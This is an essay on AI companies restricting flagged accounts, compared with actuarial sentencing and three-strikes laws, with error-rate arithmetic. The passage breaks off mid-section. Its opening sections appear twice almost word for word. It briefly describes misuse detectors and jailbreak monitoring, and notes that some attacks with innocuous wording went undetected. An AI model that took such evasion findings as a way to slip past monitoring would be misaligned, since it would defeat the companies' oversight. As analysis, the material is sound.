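# Restricting AI Users by Statistical Risk Profile, and What Actuarial Sentencing Shows About Wrong Flags

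## What it means to restrict a user by risk class

Restricting a user by risk class means limiting everything that person can do with a service because people who resemble them in some measurable way are more likely to do harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run automated systems that look for signs of misuse, such as attempts to break into other people's computers. A company with such systems can see which accounts set them off most often. It can then impose account-level restrictions, which go beyond refusing one request, by putting stricter filters on an account, moving it to a weaker model, suspending it or banning it. May a company impose these restrictions on someone because of what similar users tend to do?

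Criminal justice has long faced a similar question. American researchers have built statistical forecasts of who will reoffend since the 1920s, and parole boards and courts have acted on them. Losing a chatbot account is far less serious than spending years in prison, so conclusions about one don't automatically apply to the other. But the reasoning is similar, and in criminal justice people have spent decades counting how often it goes wrong.

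### Blocking, punishing and predicting

When a company blocks a request, it declines to answer one message without otherwise restricting the account. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes filters that may stop Claude from responding when the company's detection models flag a prompt as harmful. A flag is an automated judgement that a request, a conversation or an account may involve misuse, not a finding that anyone broke a rule. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, even a notice that a check is running does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

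Punishing a proven violation is different from restricting a user by risk class because it responds to what the user has already done. Somebody at the company examines the user's conduct, decides that it broke a rule, and imposes a penalty. The user can dispute the facts. The penalty doesn't depend on a forecast, so it might be fair even if everyone knew that the user would never break the rule again.

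A company can also restrict a user based on a prediction. OpenAI warns software developers on its *Cybersecurity checks* page that when signals of suspicious activity pass a threshold, it may temporarily revoke access to certain models while it reviews the activity. It adds that legitimate security research may occasionally trigger this. The user therefore loses access before anyone has established that they did anything wrong. This is a suspicion about the present more than a forecast, but cutting off access before the review only makes sense if the company expects some of these accounts to keep doing harm in the meantime.

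Unlike a penalty, which is a mistake if the user didn't misuse the system, a predictive restriction is a mistake if the user wasn't going to misuse it, and that is much harder for anyone to show.

### Why a strikes rule is both at once

A strike is a recorded violation, and a user who reaches a set number of strikes receives a heavier penalty. The user has usually been penalized for the earlier violations already, so if strikes punish past conduct, as they appear to, it is unclear why those violations should count again.

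Sentencing law gives two reasons for punishing people with earlier convictions more severely. The convictions may serve as a proxy for the risk of future offending, or they may make the offender more to blame for the new crime, perhaps because he failed to deal with whatever led to the earlier ones. The Robina Institute's *Criminal History Enhancements Sourcebook*, a 2015 University of Minnesota Law School survey of eighteen American sentencing systems, describes both reasons and finds that only a few systems state explicitly which one they rely on. The federal rules rely on both. The commentary in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 4* (2025) first states that a repeat offender is more culpable and so deserves greater punishment, and two sentences later that judges should consider how likely he is to offend again.

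Blame and risk call for different rules. Extra punishment based on blame should level off at some point, since culpability "caps out" under most such theories, as the Robina Institute notes, but extra punishment based on risk can keep rising as long as the risk does. *Selective Incapacitation*, an article from the early 1980s by the criminologists von Hirsch and Gottfredson, adds two further differences. A blame-based system can use only the parts of a record that bear on how culpable the earlier choices were, while a predictive one can use the age at which a person was first convicted, which has nothing to do with how bad the crime was. A predictive system can also count arrests, not only convictions as a blame-based system must.

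That last difference is awkward for AI companies. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorts requests to its GPT-5 model into risk levels, warns a customer whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels, and cuts off the customer's access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days. The company is counting flags from a classifier, which are closer to arrests than to convictions. A customer who ignores a warning is arguably more to blame than one who never got it. That seems right if the requests were harmful, but not if they were legitimate and the warning was a mistake.

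Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and it removes the filters after a period with few or no violations. Anthropic doesn't say whether it restricts these users because they are to blame or because they are a risk. Removing the filters fits risk better, since a period of good behavior is decent evidence about what users will do next, even though it doesn't make them less guilty of what they did before.

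### Three ideas from criminal justice

Actuarial classification means assigning a person to a risk class by features that are statistically linked to an outcome, and then treating the person according to the class. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* contrasts formal methods of this kind, such as an equation, with the "clinical" method, in which a person thinks the case over. Defenders of actuarial classification argue mainly that a tested formula should make fewer mistakes than a judge's hunch. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, a leading critic, describes actuarial decisions as resting on "statistical correlations between group traits and group criminal-offending rates" (quoted in *Against Judgment*, Barnes's 2008 review of his book). In crude early versions, parole forecasters sorted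 prisoners into types such as "Farm boy" and "Ne'er-do-well" and looked up the reoffending rate for each type.

Selective incapacitation is one use for such a classification. Incapacitation means that a person in prison can't commit crimes outside it. Bushway explains in *Incapacitation* that most criminologists believe a small minority of offenders commits the majority of crimes, so if officials could identify that minority in advance and hold them longer, they would prevent a lot of crime with few prison cells. The term dates from 1975, and Peter Greenwood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made it popular in 1982 with a study suggesting that robbery could fall by as much as fifteen percent without increasing the prison population. Critics soon objected, as Bushway also notes, that the extra years punish people for crimes they have not committed. An account ban is a weaker form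 of incapacitation than prison, because a banned user may be able to open another account or go to another company.

Three-strikes laws impose a very long sentence on a further conviction after two earlier qualifying ones. In November 1993, 76 percent of Washington State voters approved life without parole for people convicted of "most serious offenses" on three occasions, as the Washington Supreme Court's *State v. Thorne* records. The Washington State Legislature's *Findings and intent* (1994) gives the aim as "placing the most dangerous criminals in prison", which is about risk, but it also calls for punishment proportionate to the crime and the prior record, which sounds more like desert. California's law is similarly mixed. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ewing v. California* (2003), Justice O'Connor described it as part of a shift towards "incapacitating and deterring repeat offenders".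 The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in that case quoted a state court that had also listed retribution as an aim.

### A score and a count

A three-strikes law is much simpler than an actuarial risk score because it depends only on the number of convictions of a certain kind. A risk score combines many traits, such as the seven in Greenwood's, which included recent drug use and unemployment.

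The simplicity is sometimes deliberate. The U.S. Sentencing Commission acknowledges research showing that age and drug abuse correlate highly with reoffending, but says it left both out of its criminal history score "for policy reasons". This probably made the score somewhat less accurate, but every item in it is something that the defendant did and that a court has established. People can read the rule beforehand and avoid conduct that would raise their score, which they couldn't do if the score counted their age.

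A risk class can group people whose risks are very different. In *We can't 'incarcerate our way out of crime,'* Newburn (2026) compares someone who collects three felony convictions in two years in his early twenties with someone who collects three over fifteen years and is now in his forties. A strikes law puts both in the same class. Newburn calls selective incapacitation the logic behind these laws and concludes that they were meant to catch the people who are most dangerous now but instead catch those with the longest records.

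I think a count of past violations still raises some of the worries about judging people by statistics if we use it to predict risk.

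## What it means to restrict a user by risk class

Restricting a user by risk class means limiting everything that person can do with a service because people who resemble them in some measurable way are more likely to do harm. AI companies can do this. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run automated systems that scan for signs of misuse, such as attempts to break into other people's computers. A company with such systems can see which accounts trigger them most often. It can then put stricter filters on an account, move it to a weaker model, suspend it or ban it. These are account-level restrictions, unlike a refusal to answer one request. May a company impose them on someone because of what similar users tend to do?

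American researchers have built statistical forecasts of who will reoffend since the 1920s, and parole boards and courts have acted on them. Restricting AI users by risk class relies on similar reasoning, and criminologists have spent decades measuring how often such forecasts are wrong. But losing a chatbot account is far less serious than losing years to prison, so conclusions about one don't automatically apply to the other.

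### Blocking, punishing and predicting

When a company blocks a request, it declines to answer one message and leaves the rest of the account alone. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes filters that may stop Claude from responding when the company's detection models flag a prompt as harmful. A flag is an automated judgement that a request, conversation or account may involve misuse, not a finding that anyone broke a rule. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, even a notice about an extra check does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

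Punishing a user for a proven violation differs from restricting them by risk class because it responds to something they have already done. Someone at the company examines what the user did, decides that it broke a rule, and imposes a penalty. The user can dispute the facts. The penalty doesn't depend on a forecast, so it might be fair even if everyone knew that the user would never break the rule again.

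A company can also restrict a user based on a prediction. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for software developers, warns that when signals of suspicious activity pass a threshold, the company may temporarily revoke access to certain models while it reviews the activity. It adds that legitimate security research may occasionally trigger a flag. The user therefore loses access before anyone has established that they did anything wrong. This is more a suspicion about the present than a forecast, but cutting off access before the review only makes sense if the company expects some of these accounts to keep doing harm in the meantime.

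A predictive restriction differs from a penalty in what makes it a mistake. It is a mistake if the user wasn't going to do what it is meant to prevent, which is much harder for anyone to show than that a user didn't do what they were penalized for.

### Why a strikes rule is both at once

A strike is a recorded violation, and a user who reaches a set number of strikes receives a heavier penalty. If the user has already been punished for the earlier violations, it is unclear why they should count again, even though the heavier penalty appears to be for past conduct.

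Sentencing law gives two reasons for punishing people more severely when they have earlier convictions. The Robina Institute's *Criminal History Enhancements Sourcebook*, a 2015 survey of eighteen American sentencing systems from the University of Minnesota Law School, describes both. Earlier convictions may serve as a proxy for the risk of future offending, or they may make the offender more to blame for the new crime, perhaps because he failed to deal with whatever led to the earlier ones. Only a few of the eighteen systems state explicitly which reason they rely on. The federal rules rely on both. In the commentary to its *Annotated 2025 Chapter 4* (2025), the U.S. Sentencing Commission calls a repeat offender more culpable and so deserving of greater punishment, then discusses how likely he is to offend again.

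The choice between blame and risk matters because they call for different rules. If the reason for extra punishment is blame, the extra punishment should level off, because in most such theories, the Robina Institute notes, culpability at some point "caps out". If the reason is risk, it can keep rising as long as the risk does. *Selective Incapacitation*, an early-1980s article by the criminologists von Hirsch and Gottfredson, adds two differences in what each system can count. A blame-based system can use only convictions, and only those parts of a record that bear on how culpable the earlier choices were. A predictive system can also use arrests and a person's age at first conviction, which has little to do with how bad the crime was.

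That last difference is awkward for AI companies. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, warns a customer whose requests repeatedly reach the high thresholds, and cuts off the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. This rule counts classifier flags, which are closer to arrests than to convictions. A customer who ignores a warning seems more to blame than one who never got it, but not if the requests were legitimate and the warning was a mistake.

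Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and it lifts them after a period with few or no violations. It doesn't state whether it applies the filters because of blame or risk, but lifting them fits risk better. Such a period is decent evidence about what users will do next, though it doesn't make them less guilty of their earlier violations.

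### Three ideas from criminal justice

Actuarial classification means assigning a person to a risk class by features that correlate with an outcome, then treating the person according to the class. The psychologists Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, contrast formal methods, such as an equation, with the "clinical" method, in which a person considers the case and reaches a judgment. People who favour formulas do so mainly because they expect them to make fewer mistakes than a judge's hunch. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, a leading critic, focuses on the inputs, describing actuarial decisions as resting on "statistical correlations between group traits and group criminal-offending rates", a definition Barnes (2008) quotes in *Against Judgment*, a review of his book. In crude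 early versions, parole forecasters sorted prisoners into types such as "Farm boy" and "Ne'er-do-well" and looked up the reoffending rate for each type.

Selective incapacitation is one use for such a classification. Incapacitation means that a person in prison can't commit crimes outside it. According to Bushway's *Incapacitation*, most criminologists believe that a small minority of offenders commits the majority of crimes, so officials could prevent a lot of crime with few prison cells if they could identify that minority in advance and lock them up. The term dates from 1975. Peter Greenwood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, popularized it in 1982 with a study in which he calculated that robbery could fall by as much as fifteen percent without increasing the number of prisoners. Bushway notes that some legal scholars object to the policy because it punishes people for crimes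 they have not yet committed. An account ban is a weaker form of incapacitation than prison, because a banned user may be able to open another account or go to another company.

Three-strikes laws impose a very long sentence for a further conviction after two earlier qualifying ones. In November 1993, 76 percent of Washington State voters approved life without parole for people convicted of "most serious offenses" on three occasions, according to the Washington Supreme Court's *State v. Thorne*. The stated aim, in the Washington State Legislature's *Findings and intent* (1994), was to improve public safety by "placing the most dangerous criminals in prison". That aim concerns risk, but the voters also declared that punishment should be proportionate to the crime and the prior record, which sounds more like a concern with what offenders deserve. California's law also combines both aims. In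 the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ewing v. California* (2003), Justice O'Connor described it as part of a shift towards "incapacitating and deterring repeat offenders". The U.S. Department of Justice, in its brief in that case, quoted a state court that had also listed retribution as a purpose.

### A score and a count

A three-strikes law is much simpler than an actuarial risk score. It depends mainly on the number of convictions of a certain kind, while a risk score combines many traits. Greenwood's score used seven, including recent drug use and unemployment.

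The simplicity is sometimes deliberate. The U.S. Sentencing Commission acknowledges research showing that age and drug abuse correlate highly with reoffending, but says it left both out of its criminal history score "for policy reasons". This probably made the score less accurate, but the score rests on things that the defendant did and that a court has established. A person who reads the rule beforehand can avoid another conviction, but cannot control their age.

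Strikes laws are blunt because they can put people with very different risks in the same class. Newburn (2026), in *We can't 'incarcerate our way out of crime.'*, gives the example of someone who gets three felony convictions in two years in his early twenties and someone who gets three over fifteen years and is now in his forties. Newburn calls selective incapacitation the logic behind these laws, and concludes that they catch the people with the longest records, who are often not the most dangerous now.

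A count by itself also raises the worries about judging people by statistics. If the reason for counting is risk, a person with three strikes still gets the treatment that people with three strikes seem to call for as a group. An AI company could use either a bare count of confirmed violations or a score built from, say, the age of an account, its country and the topics of its conversations. The score might well predict better, but the user could do much less to change it.

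### Counting the mistakes

Arguments about restricting users by risk class depend on error rates, and the names of these rates often cause confusion. In an invented group of 100 users, ten would misuse the model if the company did not restrict them, and a classifier flags twenty of the 100.

| | Would misuse the model | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 78 | 80 |
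| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the trait in question, here 10 in 100. The twelve harmless users with a flag are false positives, and the two misusers without one are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless people who get a flag, here 12 of 90, or about 13 percent. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who are harmless, here 12 of 20, or 60 percent. Because both rates count the same twelve people, a company could truthfully report that it wrongly flags about 13 percent of its harmless users, and a critic could correctly reply that most of the people it flags are harmless.

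Older criminology often uses "false positive rate" for the false discovery rate. When von Hirsch and Gottfredson give Greenwood's scale a false-positive rate of 56 percent, they mean that 56 percent of the offenders it marked as high-rate were not, rather than that it mislabelled 56 percent of all the lesser offenders. Their false-negative rate is likewise the share of people marked as low or medium risk who turned out to be high-rate. Calculated that way, the invented classifier's false-negative rate is 2 in 80, or 2.5 percent, although it misses a fifth of the misusers. Anyone comparing an old rate with a modern one needs to check which group each is a percentage of.

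A company can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. If it flags more readily, it may catch the two misusers it missed but also flag more of the 78 harmless people it had left alone. If it flags less readily, it spares some of the twelve harmless people it had flagged but misses more of the ten misusers.

In practice nobody can fill in such a table directly. Once a company bans an account, it can't observe what the user would have done with it, just as a prisoner held on a forecast has no chance to prove the forecast wrong. The company can reread the request that set off the flag and check whether it was forbidden, but that doesn't show whether the user would make another. If someone asked only once, out of curiosity, and never would again, restricting them would be a mistake even though the request was flagged correctly.

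### Two complaints

People who object to this kind of restriction have two complaints, which are easy to confuse. The first is that it catches too many harmless people. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson write that the false positive loses his liberty "merely because some persons like him commit further crimes". On their account, the strength of this complaint depends on the error rate and on how much weight the prediction carries. A false discovery rate of 60 percent would be very hard to defend for a permanent ban but might be bearable for a week of stricter filters.

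The other complaint is that nobody looks at the individual. The user wants an individualised assessment, meaning a decision based on their own conduct, intent and circumstances, which they can contest. Better statistics don't provide this, because even a correctly flagged user got no hearing. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson make the related argument that punishment condemns a person, and that nobody deserves condemnation for a choice they haven't made. They think no gain in accuracy can answer this objection. It is less clear whether restricting an account condemns the user. A temporary hold hardly does, though a ban for "abuse" comes close.

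Both complaints appear in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. The writer, who works in cybersecurity recruiting, reports losing a ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after pasting in the résumés of candidates for jobs that involve attacking systems to test them. The appeal received a form reply, and the writer doubts that a person ever read it. This is one user's unverified report, but if it is accurate, anyone who had opened the conversation would have seen that the material was résumés.

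## What AI companies do to flagged accounts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, all publish rules for accounts that repeatedly set off their detection systems. The consequences range from slower answers to a permanent ban. None of them publishes how many flags lead to each consequence, and they often write "may" where a criminal statute would have "shall", so even a user who reads the rules carefully can't tell whether or when they will be penalized.

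### Stricter filters and extra checks

The mildest restrictions leave an account open but make it work less well. For example, Anthropic applies more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly violate its policies. It doesn't publish how many violations trigger these filters or how long a user must go without a violation before it lifts them, and the only way it offers to object is a feedback email address. Anthropic acknowledges that its detection produces both false positives and false negatives. A more sensitive filter will probably also flag more of a user's harmless requests. Anthropic doesn't state whether those flags count as violations. If they do, users under the stricter filters will find it harder to get them lifted.

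OpenAI slows the account down instead. Its automated systems look for a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that seem risky. In a mid-2026 version of its help page on safety checks, OpenAI says it may then check every request the account sends to certain models, whatever the subject. A biologist flagged for questions about viral proteins might have to wait for a check on a cover letter. If the answer fails the check, the user doesn't get it. Users who don't want to wait can sometimes retry with a faster but less capable model. The checks stop after a temporary period if recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria, but new requests that look risky extend that period. OpenAI doesn't mention human review. Users can click a thumbs-down button, though this doesn't immediately lift the checks, or write to support if the system repeatedly blocks a clearly benign request.

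In a later version of the page, OpenAI describes only checks on particular requests and leaves out the account-level trigger and the explanation of when the checks end. OpenAI may have dropped the rule or just stopped describing it. Either way, a user who now gets slow answers to every request can't find the reason on that page.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber abilities, and notified the user. Repeated flags could lead to restrictions on the whole account.

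### Losing access to a model

OpenAI has a harsher rule for software developers who use its API, an interface that lets their own programs send requests to its models. Developers can temporarily lose access to its most cyber-capable models for suspicious cyber activity. The restriction apparently lasts a week, since OpenAI tells developers who need access back before "the 7-day period ends" to contact support.

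A developer's product may have thousands of users, and OpenAI may not be able to tell them apart, so it asks developers to attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user, to each request. OpenAI may then cut off only the user in question, after human review and warnings, but it may cut off the whole organization if the developer doesn't send identifiers. Suppose a tutoring company's app serves 5,000 students, and one of them keeps asking for help with malware. Without identifiers, all 5,000 could lose the model, even though the other 4,999 have nothing in common with that student that predicts misuse. The rule makes some sense as pressure on developers to identify their users, but the students can't do anything about it and probably don't know it exists.

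OpenAI's warning rule for GPT-5 gives an organization seven days to stop its high-risk requests before it loses access to the model, and OpenAI doesn't say when access returns. The company can also block a single end user after what it calls a "high confidence policy violation", and currently does so for suspicious biology and chemistry activity. It says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so it apparently can't reverse a block even after recognizing it as a mistake. The developer could issue the user a new identifier, but OpenAI asks developers to keep blocked users from opening new accounts.

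Anthropic likewise adds up violations across a customer's entire API account when deciding whether to send a warning, and customers can dispute the warning by email. It may also pause an organization because of "unusual activity". Members whose own accounts are in good standing then lose access through the organization, though they can click a button to request a review.

### Suspensions and bans

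According to OpenAI's page on warnings and closures, the company may send a warning before closing an account, sometimes with a deadline for fixing the problem, and continued violations may lead to further restrictions or permanent closure. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the severity of a violation and any past or repeat violations among the factors the company considers.

OpenAI has more specific steps for some subjects. In late October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). People who seek sexual material involving children may get a warning or a temporary suspension, and repeated violations may lead to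 permanent removal (EconoTimes, *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*).

OpenAI may ban a user after a single violation. It states in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it aims to revoke access immediately once it finds a bannable offense. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. These measures make a ban somewhat more like incapacitation, at least within one company.

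It is less clear whether a person looks at the account first. In the same April 2026 statement, which is about violence, OpenAI writes that trained staff assess flagged accounts by looking at the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. That comes close to the individualized assessment that critics of actuarial methods want. But on its content moderation page, updated six days later, OpenAI writes only that its team "may review flagged content". Perhaps the fuller review is for suspected violence, and a person sees only some of the other flags.

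OpenAI users can appeal a warning, suspension or closure through a link in the notification email, and those who can't find the email about a warning or closure can use a form. OpenAI doesn't promise to decide by a deadline or to restore the account. It also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for instance by submitting "manifestly unfounded notices". This warning is presumably aimed at spam, but it might discourage users who aren't sure what they did wrong from appealing.

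Anthropic says it bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, or being created from an unsupported location. Banned users can log in to reach an appeal form, and Anthropic's Safeguards team can then investigate why the account was disabled. The company sets no time limit for the investigation and warns that replies are currently slow.

### How Microsoft scores its customers

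Microsoft's published process is the most detailed, and it looks more like a risk score than a count. The customers it covers are mostly organizations that build products on the models. Classifiers first grade the severity of harmful content in a model's inputs and outputs. A second system then looks for patterns across a customer's traffic and scores them by how frequent and severe the harmful content is and by signs of intent. Those signs include repeated "jailbreak" attempts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

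A high score doesn't by itself lead to a penalty. Another AI model usually reviews a sample of the flagged material, and authorized employees may look at cases where that model isn't confident enough. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before any suspension. The exception for "severe or recurring abuse" could cover many of the customers the monitoring catches, because Microsoft designed it to catch recurring behavior.

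Some Microsoft customers with confidential data can opt out of human review. According to Microsoft's *Data privacy*, automated review may continue for them, and if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit their access or ask them to turn human review back on. Microsoft admits in its abuse-monitoring guidance that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers, so these customers accept a higher risk of a mistake in exchange for privacy.

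Microsoft also gives its customers a tool that scores potentially abusive users between 0 and 1, based on each person's requests and behavior, if the customer sends user IDs with its requests. This is about as close as any of the companies' rules come to the scores that parole boards use. Microsoft tells customers to combine the score with other evidence and check whether the person is "truly abusive" before slowing down or suspending the account, but customers decide whether to do so. An end user who loses access this way would have to complain to the customer.

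### Restrictions based on who the user is

Some restrictions have little to do with what a user asked. Anthropic bans users for opening an account in an unsupported location, even if they have never sent a harmful request. The company gives no reason for this on its appeals page. The reason may be legal rather than a judgement that people in those places are more dangerous, but the effect on the user is the same either way.

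OpenAI's age prediction is a clearer case of actuarial classification. The company estimates whether a user is under 18 and can place them in a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. This is partly to protect teenagers, but OpenAI is also extending age-based limits to information that someone could use to hurt others. Anyone whose recent chats show warning signs of violence will get more cautious answers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes the company's plan to apply the same limits to users it predicts are minors, "even if their chats show no signs of violent intent". The limits would therefore cover a seventeen-year-old with a school project on the First World War and a thirty-year-old misclassified as a teenager.

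An adult placed in the teen version can leave it by proving their age, which can mean submitting an ID. The placement doesn't close the account, but missing the deadline for a required age check can get it disabled. In Italy, for example, OpenAI disables the account after 60 days until the user completes the check. The burden of proof therefore falls on the user. Age is easy to prove for anyone who has the documents and is willing to hand them over, but a wrongly flagged security researcher has to persuade someone that a request was legitimate, which is a matter of judgement.

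### Proving a legitimate purpose

Many cybersecurity requests look the same whether they come from an attacker or a defender. OpenAI acknowledged in *Trusted access for cyber*, which announced its first program for verified security workers, that safeguards against misuse had made good-faith work harder. OpenAI and Anthropic now let people apply in advance for looser safeguards.

OpenAI's program has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analyzing malware and checking software patches, and it makes certain models refuse less often. Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks on an organization's own systems and other advanced testing, and it also gives access to models built for cybersecurity. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, verify their identity and own a physical security key. The newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra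 and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards under Blue, so independent researchers normally can't get looser safeguards on them. OpenAI mentions that some individuals have Red access as an exception.

Daybreak also isn't available in every region. If OpenAI rejects an applicant at the identity check, its support staff can't override or explain the decision. OpenAI has apologized for removing some individual Blue users' access after a technical error on its part. Those users had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

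OpenAI restricts access more tightly in biology, accepting applications only from researchers at approved organizations. In the forum post *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user reports working in a lab and paying for a top-tier personal subscription but being unable to apply.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
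|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access | Organizations only, up to 75 users | Authorized attacks and exploit development |
| Specialized Access | Organizations only, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and anyone it rejects can reapply after seven days. The evidence for Red Team Access is much harder to assemble. A testing firm without a recognized accreditation or a public record of finding vulnerabilities must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and produce a recent client reference or test report, so a new firm with good people could easily fail. For Specialized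 Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government.

Anthropic may exclude organizations because of the legal environment in which they operate or the risk that someone could compel them to hand over access, according to an October 2026 version of the program's page. It also takes "a more cautious approach" to organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria depend on an applicant's country and clients, which an honest applicant can do little to change. The program therefore relies on some crude classification, even though it is supposed to help people avoid it.

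Both programs also assess the applicant's credentials rather than the request that caused trouble. That helps professional defenders, but probably not the recruiter who reported losing a ChatGPT account over job candidates' résumés, because recruiting isn't security work. Students and hobbyists may not qualify either, and Anthropic's program excludes users on its free plan, including those who can't afford a subscription. However, many ordinary security tasks, such as reviewing code, don't require approval.

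### How close the rules come to three strikes

A pure three-strikes law has a fixed number of strikes, strikes that never expire, an automatic penalty, and no discretion for the judge. No rule described here has all four features. The table lists the rules from most to least similar to such a law.

| Rule | Fixed count | Automatic penalty | Expiry | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: loss of GPT-5 after a warning | No number, but a deadline of usually seven days | Yes, as written | None stated | Little |
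| OpenAI: closure for repeated violations | No number | No | None, since closure is permanent | Wide |
| OpenAI: loss of cyber models in the API | Unpublished threshold | Not necessarily | Apparently seven days | Some, with human review before it cuts off a single end user |
| OpenAI: checks on every request (mid-2026) | Unpublished volume | Apparently | When risky activity falls | Little |
| Anthropic: more sensitive filters | No number | No | After a period with few or no violations | Wide |
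| Microsoft: suspension for abuse | None, since it uses a score | No | None stated | Wide, usually with a chance to explain |
| OpenAI: planned limits for predicted minors | None | Apparently | When the user proves they are an adult | Little |

The GPT-5 rule is the closest to a criminal strikes law because OpenAI writes that it stops access if the requests continue, rather than that it may stop access. The rule is gentler in that the organization gets a warning and a week to act on it, but arguably harsher because it counts flags rather than convictions.

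Keeping the count secret is a significant departure from three-strikes laws. A person with two convictions in Washington State can find out that a third could mean life in prison, which is supposed to deter them, but a Claude user with two violations doesn't know whether a third matters. Companies have a decent reason for secrecy, because someone who knew that the fifth attempt brings a ban could safely make four. But it also harms honest users. A security researcher who could see the count might apply for verification before reaching the limit, or move the riskier work elsewhere.

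The temporary restrictions are much easier to defend because they expire. If Anthropic's filters or OpenAI's checks flag a harmless person, the restriction should end without anyone having to admit the mistake, unless the person's ordinary work keeps triggering the system, as a biologist's or penetration tester's well might.

Discretion lets a reviewer at Microsoft accept a user's good explanation, which a judge under a strict three-strikes law couldn't do, but it also lets the company suspend one customer and spare another for the same conduct. Outsiders can't tell from the rules alone how often either happens.

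The limits for predicted minors are at the bottom of the table because they aren't based on violations. But they are the closest to actuarial prediction, since they depend on the group a user seems to belong to.

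## Why rare misuse produces many wrong flags

Most of these rules start from a flag, and most flags can be wrong even when the detector is good. In the invented group of 100 users described earlier, one user in ten would misuse the model, yet 60 percent of the flagged users were harmless. If misuse is much rarer than that, the harmless share can exceed 60 percent even with a detector that wrongly flags only one harmless user in a thousand.

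### The arithmetic

In another invented example, a company has 100 million users and 1 in 10,000 of them misuses its model. That makes 10,000 misusers and 99,990,000 harmless users. The company's detector catches 90 percent of the misusers, which is 9,000 people, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, which is 99,990 people. Of the 108,990 people flagged, about 8.3 percent are misusers, so the false discovery rate is almost 92 percent.

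The same calculation works for any detector. Call the base rate b, the share of misusers the detector catches d, and the false-positive rate f. Flagged misusers make up b × d of all users, and flagged harmless people make up (1 − b) × f. So:

false discovery rate = (1 − b) × f ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

The chance that a flag is right, p, is one minus this.

The reason for this result is easier to see with odds. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds before the flag, b ÷ (1 − b), multiplied by d ÷ f, which is how many times likelier a misuser is to be flagged than a harmless person. In the example, d ÷ f is 900, so a flag is strong evidence. But the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so the flag raises them to only about 1 to 11.

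Even if the detector caught all 10,000 misusers, the share of its flags that are correct would rise only from 8.3 percent to about 9.1 percent. For half its flags to be correct without catching more misusers, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.009 percent, or one harmless user in 11,000.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real base rate of misuse. The companies may not know it either, because they see only the misuse they detect, and their ban totals have the same limitation. Criminologists had an easier problem in this respect, since reoffending is common among released prisoners.

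### Measured error rates

Corll (2026, *Peak + Accumulation*) tested a formula that looks for suspicious phrases in each message and combines them into a score for the whole conversation. It caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8 percent) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.20 percent). So 81.5 percent of its flags were correct, and Corll takes this as evidence that the phrase list is specific enough for real use.

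Attacks made up 5.5 percent of the test conversations, probably far more than in ordinary traffic. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were an attack and the formula's error rates stayed the same, about 0.75 percent of its flags would be correct.

The test was also easier than real use in some ways. The attacks were synthetic, and Corll built nearly all of them around phrases from an existing collection of attack prompts. Nearly all the harmless conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and Corll used only those in which every message was labelled non-toxic. Even so, the formula wrongly flagged role-play, creative writing and ordinary discussion of what AI can do. It also caught none of the attacks in two other collections, which used innocuous wording. Corll left those out of the results as a different kind of problem.

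In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared eleven detection systems on single messages. They sorted 990 prompts into benign, borderline and harmful, and made more than 5,000 disguised versions of them. Six of the systems were general-purpose models that they simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, and the other five were specialized filters.

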